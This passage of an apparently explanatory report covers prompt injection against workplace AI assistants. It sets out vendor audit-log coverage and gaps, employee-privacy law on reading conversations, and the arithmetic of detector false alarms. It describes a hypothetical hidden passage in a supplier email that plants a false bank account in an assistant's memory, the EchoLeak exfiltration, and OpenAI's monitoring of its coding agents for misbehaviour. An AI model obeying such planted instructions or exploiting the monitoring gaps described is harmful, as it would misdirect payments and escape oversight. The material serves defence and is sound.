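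For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the export contains prompts, responses and details such as the user and time, according to OpenAI's *Governance* guide. But it covers only sessions where people sign in through ChatGPT. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, points out that automated jobs often use an API key (a password for software) and that these sessions don't appear in the export. Records of these jobs would be particularly useful because nobody watches the jobs as they run. OpenAI requires ChatGPT sign-in for its own use of Codex, so the activity appears in its compliance logs.

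OpenAI also offers agents that a whole workplace can share. Their logs include memory events and the connections the agents use, and at least 99% of events appear within 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. A company can use these logs to investigate an attack, but they can arrive far too late to stop an email.

Anthropic's audit log contains even less about a conversation than Microsoft's. Anthropic lists events such as signing in, uploading a file and creating or deleting a conversation. The log has no chat text, and the list includes nothing like Copilot's record of the resources behind an answer. Anthropic's separate Compliance API is much more useful. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes session records that combine prompts, responses and tool activity for Cowork, an agent that handles files and browses the web,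 and Claude Code, which writes software. With such records, an investigator could compare Dana's request with the email that the assistant tried to send.

This coverage is new and still in beta. Before that, Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* page gave missing audit coverage as the university's main reason for keeping Cowork turned off. The audit log still lacked equivalent coverage in September 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). The export also leaves out sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so two teams in one company could use the same Claude model and have very different records.

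Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the logged details as the user, the application, the type of action, the time and the device. The list doesn't include the prompt or whether an injection was detected, though Google warns that the list is incomplete. Companies can use Google Vault to search and export prompts and responses from the Gemini app. Vault's retention rules don't apply to Gemini features built into other applications, according to a Google notice in TaxHeal's *Google Vault now supports retention rules and litigation holds for Gemini app*.

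If Dana asked Gemini in Gmail to summarise the supplier's email, her company might therefore have no copy of the summary. It could still have evidence that Gemini opened the email, because Google has announced a log event for this in a notice that devicebase reproduces.

Vendors often release new products before adding logs for them. Google did not add full audit logs for Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about collections of sources, until September 2026. OpenAI released its Atlas browser to businesses without compliance logs, and its *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* page advised them not to use it with confidential data. OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working in August 2026. The Next Web reports that Atlas's features moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and into a second browser that agents use on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's overview of its compliance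 logs mentions neither browser, so a company should run a test session and check that it appears in the exported logs before letting agents browse.

### Assistants that the company hasn't approved

All these records depend on staff using an assistant the company pays for. If Dana pastes the supplier's document into a free chatbot, the conversation belongs to her personal account, and her company can't export it from the vendor.

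By monitoring a company's network and browsers, Microsoft can record some activity in the AI tools the company knows least about. These records appear in the same audit log as those from approved Microsoft assistants, but under a separate type, AIAppInteraction. The company has to turn the feature on, and Microsoft charges for each record and keeps it for 180 days. Audit logging for approved Microsoft assistants has no extra charge.

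Controls on the device are also limited. On a Windows computer the company has enrolled, Microsoft's software can warn or stop Dana when she tries to paste card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser. It can do nothing on her own phone. If she forwards the document to her personal email and opens it there, the company's records end with the forwarded message.

An injection in a personal chatbot is less dangerous in one respect, because the chatbot can't open the company's invoices or send mail from Dana's work account. But an injected chatbot can still give her a slanted summary, which she may use at work. If it has memory, it may also store the false account number where the company can't find or delete it.

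Whether the company gets a record of Copilot use depends more on the account than on the device. Microsoft creates Copilot's audit records on its own servers, so the company should still get one if Dana uses Copilot on her phone with her work account. It loses only the evidence that exists on the device, such as the full web address in Microsoft's example of the slanted news article.

### Agents that don't know their users

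Companies can also build agents that anyone with access can use without signing in. Dana's company might put one on its website to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices, and the record of a session might then not identify the user.

For a direct attack, this removes the most useful fact in the record, the user's name. The company would know that somebody had tried to manipulate the agent and roughly where they were, but it couldn't suspend their account or check what else they had done. The name matters less for an indirect attack, because the person using the agent usually didn't write the injection, and the investigator would start from the document that contained it. However, she couldn't contact the people who had received false answers. If one of them was a supplier who had been given the wrong bank details, the company would have to wait for a complaint.

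### Running the assistant in-house

A company can close many of these gaps by running an open model on its own machines. Its engineers control the software that assembles the model's input, so they can record every document, prompt, response, tool call and memory retrieval in full. They can also save a detector's scores, choose its threshold, and read the model's activations, as TaskTracker requires. None of this happens by default. For instance, someone has to add a log event for memories that the software retrieves.

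Putting the system on an isolated network also prevents some leaks. EchoLeak would have failed there because the chat window couldn't have requested an image from the attacker's server. But the company still has to bring in documents from suppliers, and these can contain a hidden passage that could distort a summary or plant a false account number that Dana later uses for a payment.

The company also has to provide everything the vendor used to provide, starting with the detectors. Liu's comparison showed how poor a choice of detector can be, but a company with full records can at least test detectors itself. It can collect harmless tool outputs from its own agent, plant known attacks in copies of them, and measure each detector's false-positive and false-negative rates at several thresholds.

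Detection needs computing power too. Suppose the company's assistants read 100,000 documents a day, each long enough that Prompt Guard 2 must scan it in five pieces. At 92 milliseconds per piece, a single data-centre chip would take about 13 hours to scan them one after another. AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per check, so checking 100,000 actions a day would keep nine or ten chips busy around the clock. A company might reasonably reserve AgentWatcher for payments and outgoing mail.

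A company that moves to a small model of its own could keep much better records of attacks, but many more attacks could succeed. In the tests on compliance documents, small open models followed far more injected instructions than Claude Sonnet 5 did, so the company's model may need more protection. Larger open models may narrow the gap, but they cost more to run.

A company that runs its own assistant also has to keep it updated, which means finding out about a flaw, obtaining or writing a fix, and testing it. On an isolated network, somebody also has to carry the new files in, and the old detector stays in use until they do.

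New attacks may be the hardest problem for an isolated company. A vendor with many customers can study an attack on one and protect the rest. An isolated company learns only from attacks it notices on itself and from what others publish. It can import new detectors and examples of attacks without sending conversations out. But defenses that stop published attacks may fail against others, so the company also needs people who can write test attacks suited to its own documents and tools.

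## Who may read the conversations?

The full records that help a company investigate an attack are mostly what Dana and her colleagues typed and what suppliers and customers sent them, and having those records doesn't give the company a right to read them.

### What the conversations contain

People ask chatbots about things they might not raise with a colleague. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) mentions health concerns, legal worries and emotional support, and some employees will ask about these from a work account. A company's assistant also handles client secrets, advice from lawyers and information about outsiders. The supplier's email may contain the name and phone number of the clerk who sent it. The clerk will never see the monitoring policy of Dana's employer, which Dana can read.

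Full records can also undo a company's access restrictions. If the finance director asks the assistant to compare two board papers, the record contains passages from both. A security analyst who isn't allowed to open the papers could read those passages in the log.

Three groups might want to read this text: the employer, the assistant's vendor and an outside security firm.

### Employers under European law

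The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information about identifiable people, including employees and the supplier's clerk. Article 5 allows a company to collect this information only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, the company must also tell people the purpose when it obtains their data. If Dana's company stores conversations to detect injections, a manager can't simply search them later to find out which employees plan holidays at work.

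The company must also need the data for that purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Principles of Data Protection* that a company should process personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. An audit log can list the colleagues whose assistants opened the supplier's document, so nobody needs to read conversations for that. But an investigator probably does need the text to find out whether Dana's assistant obeyed the hidden passage. Data minimisation then limits her to the session in which the assistant read the document, rather than everything Dana asked that week.

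Consent is a weak legal basis for monitoring at work, because employees can't easily refuse. A company is more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests". The GDPR's preamble gives network security as an example, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The company must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to those people and explain how it will reduce them. European regulators' guidance gives systematic monitoring of employees' internet activity as an example of processing that needs an assessment, so scanning every conversation with an assistant very probably needs one too.

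### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading European case on reading employees' messages predates AI assistants. A Romanian company recorded everything that an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, sent and received on Yahoo Messenger over several days. It confronted him with a 45-page transcript of his exchanges with his brother and fiancée, then dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It listed six factors that national courts should weigh:

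| Factor | What it could mean for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Notice | Staff know in advance that the company may monitor conversations, and how |
| Extent | Recording which files the assistant opened intrudes less than reading prompts. The number of readers and the length of the monitoring also matter |
| Reasons | Reading the text needs a stronger justification than recording activity |
| Less intrusive methods | The company has considered whether an audit log or an automatic scan would be enough |
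| Consequences | Using the text to delete a false memory is easier to defend than using it to discipline Dana |
| Safeguards | Nobody can open the text unless staff had advance notice that this might happen |

Bărbulescu's employer had banned personal use and told staff that it had dismissed someone for breaking the rule. The court did not accept this as notice of monitoring. A company that only forbids personal questions to its assistant therefore hasn't told its staff that anyone may read their questions.

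The court also examined the reasons for the monitoring. A Romanian court had mentioned possible damage to computer systems, legal liability and the loss of trade secrets, but the European court called these risks theoretical because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. By the same reasoning, "cyber threats" in general would be a poor justification for reading Dana's conversations, but an alarm on a particular document she had used would be a much better one. The judgment concerned people reading one man's messages, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat software that scans everybody's. Known attacks such as EchoLeak do make the risk more than theoretical.

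### German works councils

In many German companies, employees elect a works council to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts interpret "designed" to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. So a company generally needs the council's agreement to keep per-user logs, even if it wants them only to catch outside attackers. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

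In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request for a temporary injunction to stop an employer from letting staff use AI tools such as ChatGPT. The employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, let staff use the tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that employees used ChatGPT only through their browsers, and that the court saw no risk of surveillance by the employer. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer had no access to those records.

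Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT über Privataccounts* (2024) limits the ruling to employers that provide no AI system of their own. A company that gives its staff Copilot accounts and can export their conversations is in almost the opposite position. The company in the case avoided the council's veto by having staff use private accounts, but this is awkward for security because it would have no records of an attack. If it moved staff to accounts it could monitor, it would need to negotiate with the council.

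A written agreement negotiated with the council can settle who may read a conversation, for what reasons and with whose approval. It would also provide some of the notice and safeguards that the European Court of Human Rights expects.

### Employers in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, with exceptions for consent and some business uses, so employers usually ask staff to acknowledge a policy saying that the employer may monitor work accounts. A few states, including New York, require written notice. California's privacy law covers employees' data and requires its collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

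In most of the US, an employer mainly has to tell its staff about the monitoring. A European employer also has to show that it needs the text and couldn't manage with less. A company with offices in both places could follow the European rules everywhere, or keep fuller records in the US and accept that investigators will have less evidence from its European offices when an attack reaches both.

### The AI Act's six months

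The GDPR limits how long companies keep personal data, but the EU's AI Act will require some of them to keep logs. Under *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, companies that use a high-risk AI system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, though data protection law can change this period. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

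These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. Most systems already on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

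An assistant that summarises suppliers' emails probably isn't high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants is likely to be. Annex III also includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. A company that used its injection monitor to rate employees could therefore bring the monitor itself under the Act.

Six months is 181 to 184 days, so Microsoft's standard 180 days of audit data would be slightly too short. Companies with a high-risk assistant should check their settings before the deadline. The article doesn't mention conversation text, so it gives companies no clear reason to keep every prompt for six months.

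### What the vendor may read

Vendors have their own reason to examine conversations, which is to catch customers who misuse their models. Microsoft describes how it does this for the models that companies rent through Azure to build their own assistants:

1. A filter checks each prompt and response for harmful content as the model runs.
2. A separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse. It may select a sample of prompts and responses for review, by default with another AI model. This automated review doesn't store the text.
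3. If necessary, Microsoft employees read text that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number from a secure workstation, after a team manager approves. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Some customers can apply to opt out of human review. If Microsoft agrees, it no longer stores text for its reviewers, and the customer can confirm this by checking that the ContentLogging setting is "false". Automated review may continue. If it detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

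A zero-retention contract is broader, because the vendor agrees not to keep prompts and responses after processing them, though it may still scan them as they pass through. The customer has to check which features the contract covers. On Azure, for instance, some optional features store conversation history in the customer's own area so the assistant can continue a long task, and opting out of human review doesn't turn those features off.

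Opting out may do little direct harm to the detection of indirect injections, because Microsoft's abuse reviewers look for customers who break its rules, not for attacks on those customers. It does more harm to the investigation of attacks that were missed. Suppose the vendor's classifier misses the supplier's email and Dana's company asks for help seven weeks later. With zero retention, the vendor has no copy of the email. Unless the company supplies one, the vendor can't run the email through an improved classifier, search other customers' stored conversations for the same passage, or use the attack as a training example.

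The company therefore has to keep its own copy if it wants to investigate. Zero retention still reduces the number of organisations that hold the text and lets the company decide who reads it.

### Bringing in an outside firm

An outside security firm may receive more text than a company expects. The external monitors for Copilot Studio, for example, receive chat history and tool outputs along with each proposed tool call. The firm could receive text that the company doesn't let its own analysts read.

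Under the GDPR, such a firm normally acts as a processor, which may use the data only on the company's documented instructions. The contract needs to specify whether the firm stores conversations, whether its employees can open them, and whether it may use them to improve its detector for other customers. Improving the detector this way could help all its customers, since the firm may see the same attack at several companies, but the firm would also be using Dana's conversations for its own purposes.

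Outside review can also anger users. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let other companies review millions of conversations without consent. A company could face similar complaints if it sends its staff's conversations to a security firm without telling the staff.

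A company can avoid much of this by running the firm's detector on its own machines. The firm then sees no text, but it also can't learn from attacks on that company.

### Conversations as evidence in lawsuits

A court may order a company to hand over stored conversations, whatever the company stored them for. In the best-known example, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, as part of the copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reports that the order covered consumer accounts, small-business accounts and customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software, even if users had deleted their chats. OpenAI normally deleted such content after 30 days. Customers using their own software were exempt if they had zero-retention agreements.

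The court ended the continuing duty that October, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of logs, including prompts and answers. Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) explains that the court considered the logs relevant and thought that anonymisation and limits on access would reduce the harm to privacy.

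The same court refused to make the New York Times hand over records of its own use of AI. It found the records irrelevant to the main issue and the burden of reviewing them disproportionate in any case. The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries. The court estimated that checking them for legally protected material alone would take over 1,300 hours, or about a minute per entry, and cost at least $1 million. A thousand employees who each sent ten prompts a day would produce 80,000 entries in eight working days.

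Courts sometimes order the disclosure of redacted names and details. In December 2026 a US judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep a user's ChatGPT records confidential in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and ordered the records released with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

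Legal advice needs particular care. In the US, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between clients and their lawyers out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Claude to analyse his legal position, and agents found 31 of the resulting documents on devices they seized from his home. Subject to Inquiry's *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) explains that Judge Jed Rakoff denied the documents protection because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to others, including the government. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

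The ruling doesn't cover business accounts with stricter terms. Subject to Inquiry predicts that contracts that forbid training and limit retention will strengthen a claim of privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026), however, argues that the reasoning extends to some business services. Until courts settle this, a company would be wise to exclude its legal department's conversations from routine human review or have its lawyers supervise that review. Automatic scanning can continue, because an injection could reach the lawyers' documents too.

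### Erasing data that is also evidence

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, for example when the company no longer needs it for the original purpose. Suppose Dana leaves her job on 1 June and asks the company to erase her history with the assistant. If the company deletes everything, it loses the session in which the attack began, three weeks before the supplier complains.

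Despite this right, a company may keep data that it needs for legal claims or must keep by law. After the supplier complains, Dana's company could probably rely on the exception for legal claims. On 1 June, however, nobody suspects an attack, and the company can't keep every conversation forever in case one turns out to matter. Its case would be stronger if it had already told staff that it keeps conversations for, say, 60 days to investigate security incidents. It could then argue that it still needed the session for its original purpose.

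The company may also be able to separate the evidence from the personal details. The attacker's hidden passage contains no information about Dana. The company could keep the email, a record of the memory write and the account number, and delete her other questions. It might also have to delete the assistant's answer, which would make it harder to show how the assistant responded.

Routine deletion probably destroys more evidence than individual requests do, because it applies to everyone. A company that expects a lawsuit has to suspend deletion of relevant records. Susskind advises lawyers to mention AI chat histories explicitly when they tell clients what to preserve. If Dana's company forgot to suspend deletion in June, it could lose the evidence in July even though it knew about the attack.

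Storing less personal data sometimes improves security as well. Microsoft recommends blocking payment details, passwords and government identity numbers from an agent's memory. Under that rule, Dana's assistant would not have saved the attacker's account number.

### Monitoring with less reading

The first argument for privacy is that almost everything an analyst would find by browsing employees' conversations has nothing to do with attacks, and some of it could embarrass or harm the people involved. Stored text can also leak, attract curious managers or end up in court. Employees who expect someone to read their questions may switch to personal chatbots, which the company can't monitor at all.

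Security teams still have good reasons to want the text, especially for attacks that no classifier flagged. The text can also protect employees. Without it, Dana may appear to have sent money to a fraudster of her own accord, but the full record would show that the account number came from a hidden passage.

Companies can reduce the conflict in several ways:

| Design | Benefit for privacy | Cost for detection | Cost for investigation |
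|---|---|---|---|
| Scan automatically and keep only the verdict | The monitor leaves no text for anyone to read or demand | The company can't rescan old text with a better detector | Nobody can check a false alarm or see what an attack requested |
| Redact text before storing it | Names and numbers don't appear in the log | Little, if the scan comes first | Redaction may remove the detail that connects two events |
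| Delete text quickly | Less text exists at any time | Rescanning covers only recent text | Evidence of slow attacks disappears |
| Require a second person's approval to open text | One analyst can't browse alone | None for automatic scanning | Investigations take longer |

Keeping only the classifier's verdict gives the most privacy but leaves the company dependent on the classifier. A company can reduce this dependence by also keeping the text of flagged sessions, which lets an analyst recognise false alarms, but it still has no text to examine when the classifier misses an attack.

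Redaction is harder than it sounds. In the copyright case, OpenAI said that anonymising 20 million conversations would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder (2025). In Dana's case, redaction could also hide the best evidence, because an investigator has to match the account number in the payment to the one in memory. The software could instead replace each number with a code:

code = HMAC(secret key, account number)

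HMAC is a standard function that always gives the same code for the same key and number. The investigator can therefore see that the two account numbers match without seeing either. Someone without the key can't find the number by computing codes for every possible account. Under the GDPR the codes are still personal data, since anyone with the key can check whether a code belongs to a particular account.

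Retention periods need to reflect how long attacks take to discover. With a 30-day limit, Dana's company would already have deleted the conversation in which the attack began by the time the supplier complained. It would still have the conversation about the payment, but only for another two days. A 60-day limit would preserve both.

A second approval works best for text that the company has decided to keep. Microsoft, for example, uses manager approvals for its own reviewers. A second approval protects Dana from a curious analyst but not from a court order, because the text still exists. It can also delay an urgent investigation, so the company needs someone available to approve requests at night. Blocking an email or suspending an agent shouldn't require this approval, since neither requires anyone to read the conversation.

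For most companies, combining these options makes more sense than choosing one. Dana's company could scan everything automatically, keep activity records for a year, delete ordinary conversations after 60 days and keep flagged ones for longer. Two people would have to agree before anyone opened a conversation, and staff would know all this in advance. The company could then have investigated the false account number in June even if no classifier had flagged the email. If the supplier had waited until August to complain, the unflagged conversation would already have been deleted.

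## What happens to detection when agents generate millions of events?

Automatic scanning lets Dana's company check everything its assistants read without anyone opening a conversation, but it also gives the detector far more chances to be wrong. A false-positive rate that looks small in a test on a few hundred emails can mean thousands of false alarms a day once agents read mail, documents and database records continuously.

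### Sixteen real alarms and 20,000 false ones

The formula that gave the precision of Leong's detector comes from simple counting. Suppose the assistants read *N* texts a day and a share *p* of them contain injections. The detector flags a fraction TPR of the *N* × *p* injected texts, and a fraction FPR of the *N* × (1 − *p*) harmless ones. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels because it appears in every term:

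precision = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

A bigger company therefore gets more alarms, but the same proportion of them are real.

Now suppose that agents at Dana's company read 2 million texts a day, of which 20 contain injections, and that the detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%:

real alarms = 20 × 0.80 = 16

false alarms = 1,999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 20,000

precision = 16 / 20,016 ≈ 0.08%

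An analyst would have to open about 1,250 alarms to find one attack. Catching more attacks hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 20 would still have a precision of only 0.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 16 false ones a day:

FPR = 16 / 1,999,980 ≈ 0.0008%

That is eight false alarms per million harmless texts. Confirming that a detector was this good would be hard. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The company would therefore have to test the detector on about 375,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm. Horizon-Labs, which did best in Liu's comparison, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs. Its true rate could still be 0.9%, which would mean nearly 18,000 false alarms a day for this company.

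### Harmless text about security

Detectors make many more mistakes on some kinds of harmless text than on others. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark built to measure this difference. Its main part has 35,000 prompts, about half of them injections. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on most of these prompts and kept the rest for testing, with all paraphrases of a prompt in the same set. They also ran four existing detectors without retraining them.

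Separate test sets cover disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects, changed formatting, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The harmless set has 1,472 prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult.

Shire and Kim's best detector, a DeBERTa model, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of the harmless public prompts about security and related topics and 48% of the ones they wrote themselves. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10% of the public ones, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the main test. Vocabulary seems to explain much of the problem. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the 1,472 harmless prompts. A detector based on word counts gave a score of 0.85 to a request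 for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking, which is the kind of text a company's own security team routinely writes.

A higher threshold doesn't fix this. In one training run, the DeBERTa model gave 32% of the harmless set a score of at least 0.9, so a threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let through many attacks. More training data helped only partly. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples that mentioned security, false alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on their own prompts but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. A vendor that trains and tests on examples it wrote itself could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had solved the problem.

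Formatting made detection less accurate, as it did in Liu's tests. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts from this set in JSON, a format many tools use to return data, the DeBERTa model flagged 72% of them.

They also calculated how precision falls as attacks become rarer:

| Harmless prompts : injections | Precision, DeBERTa (%) | Precision, DistilBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 89.3 | 81.3 |
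| 99 : 1 | 43.1 | 28.4 |
| 999 : 1 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

If one text in 100,000 is an attack, as assumed for Dana's company, the DeBERTa model's precision would be below 0.1%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the figures in the table imply an FPR of about 1.3%, which is close to the model's FPR on ordinary prompts. If just 5% of the company's texts resembled the public prompts about security, they would cause more false alarms than the other 95%.

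The benchmark consists of single English prompts, and Shire and Kim chose the harmless ones to provoke mistakes, so the 31% figure isn't a forecast for any real company. A company can get a better estimate by running the detector on a week of text from its own IT department.

### Long documents and long tasks

Many detectors split a document into pieces, called windows, and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, work out what this does to the error rate. If each window has a probability *p* of a false alarm, a harmless document with *N* windows escapes only if all of them do:

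document FPR = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The DeFuse detector looks for instructions that wait for a later trigger. It checks text in 15-word windows, moving forward five words at a time. A 2,000-word document with a planted passage has 402 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would flag 98% of harmless documents of that size. That figure assumes that mistakes in different windows are independent. Neighbouring windows share ten words, so mistakes would tend to cluster and the true figure would be somewhat lower.

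Their measurements still show a steep rise. At a fixed threshold, DeFuse flagged 6.4% of harmless texts of 20 words, 31% at 100 words, 86% at 500 and all of them at 2,000. The detector hadn't lost its ability to distinguish attacks, since its AUC at 2,000 words was still 0.998. The threshold was simply wrong for documents of that length. To hold the document rate at α, the operator needs a per-window rate of:

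window FPR = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*)

To keep false alarms to 1% of documents when each document has 402 windows, a detector can flag only about 0.0025% of harmless windows, or one in 40,000. A threshold that works for emails may therefore be useless for longer documents such as reports. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless emails. The same threshold flagged 84% of full-length government reports.

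The same arithmetic explains why detectors in Liu's comparison stopped a larger share of tasks than of single outputs. If a detector checks 20 texts per task and has a false positive rate of 1%, about 18% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

### What a detector catches on a fixed budget

A company could instead decide how many false alarms it can afford, and then find out how many attacks the detector still catches. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, did this in May 2026 for budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts, then tested them on more prompts from the same sources and on three unfamiliar collections. Their DeBERTa model caught these shares of attacks:

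| Test set | At 1% FPR (%) | At 5% FPR (%) | At 10% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 74.4 | 94.5 | 97.2 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 33.7 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| Injections and harmless text with suspicious words | 35.2 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| A standard injection benchmark | 9.8 | 29.3 | 45.4 |

The top row comes from only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. These detectors were trained on 694 prompts and are probably weaker than a well-funded vendor's. But they do much worse on unfamiliar text, and a company's own documents will be unfamiliar to most detectors it can buy.

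LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses ProtectAI's classifier, did better than the DeBERTa model on the standard benchmark, where it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR). On the set with suspicious but harmless words, it caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% FPR and none at 1%. The best detector also depended on the allowed FPR. Akinrele and Gowda found that a simple word-count model had the best overall score on that set, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% FPR.

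Even the strictest budget in the study is about 1,250 times larger than the 0.0008% that would give Dana's company even odds.

### How common are real attacks?

The company can't calculate its precision without knowing *p*, and the public evidence gives very different values. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the counts described earlier in this report, together with a new figure for web pages, would mean:

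| Text | Share with an injection | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| Public text on GitHub | 1 in 3.3 million | About 41,000 |
| Web pages | 1 in 124,000 | About 1,550 |
| Résumés with explicit hidden instructions | At most 1 in 1,000 | At least 12 |
| Résumés with any hidden injection, broadly defined | About 1 in 100 | About 1.2 |

The same detector could be a reasonable tool for a recruitment team and hopeless for a team of programmers.

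The web figure comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. That rate is close to the one assumed for Dana's company, but it doesn't support that assumption.

Agents don't visit web pages at random. The 9,676 pages with injections belonged to 285 sites, so an agent that relies on one of those sites might encounter injections every day, while another might never encounter any. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites.

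Many of the injections were not attacks on the reader. In the full collection, which included results from two other search services, roughly 4,000 of 15,387 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Many were also in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, so an agent given only the page's text would never read them. A detector that flagged a notice telling AI systems to stay away would be correct by the usual definition, but an analyst would close the alarm within seconds.

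Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections in Common Crawl, which is useful evidence of a trend. But it published no total, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also found pranks, attempts at search promotion, and instructions meant to help AI systems summarise a page. The attempts to steal data were mostly crude and looked like individual experiments.

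The security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but it found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates behind 95% of cases. People can copy a popular phrase without working together, however, and the researchers saw no proof of coordination.

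Neither search covers the texts that matter most to Dana. An attacker who plants text on a website has to wait for an agent to visit, but one who sends email can choose the company, department and day. The rate of attacks may also change abruptly. If someone sends the same malicious email to 500 employees in one morning, the company will receive more attacks that day than in the previous three weeks.

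It might seem possible to estimate *p* from the number of alarms:

*p* = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the invented case, the detector flags 1.0008% of texts. If the company knows the FPR is exactly 1%, the formula correctly gives 20 attacks a day. If it believes the FPR is 0.99%, the formula gives 273. When attacks are this rare, a tiny error in the FPR changes the estimate more than the attacks do, so somebody has to read the alarms.

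### How much agents do and how much people can read

OpenAI has published one of the few measurements of how much activity a company's own agents generate. In March 2026 it disclosed that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK. If "tens of millions" means 20 million or more, that is at least 130,000 sessions a day, and each may contain many tool calls. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, triggered alerts of moderate severity, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. Many of these came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no session triggered an alert at the highest level.

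A small team can handle seven alerts a day. However, the monitor checked for agent misbehaviour in general, and how much it missed can't be determined from OpenAI's figures. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees are unlikely to notice an attack that the agent's final answer doesn't mention.

Figures for analysts' workload on injection alarms are even scarcer. A rough lower limit is the New York court's estimate of about a minute per entry for reviewing the newspaper's AI records. At that speed, 20,000 alarms would take 333 hours, or a full day's work for 42 people. If analysts had to open the document and trace what the agent did, each alarm could easily take five minutes, and the same day's work would require more than 200 people.

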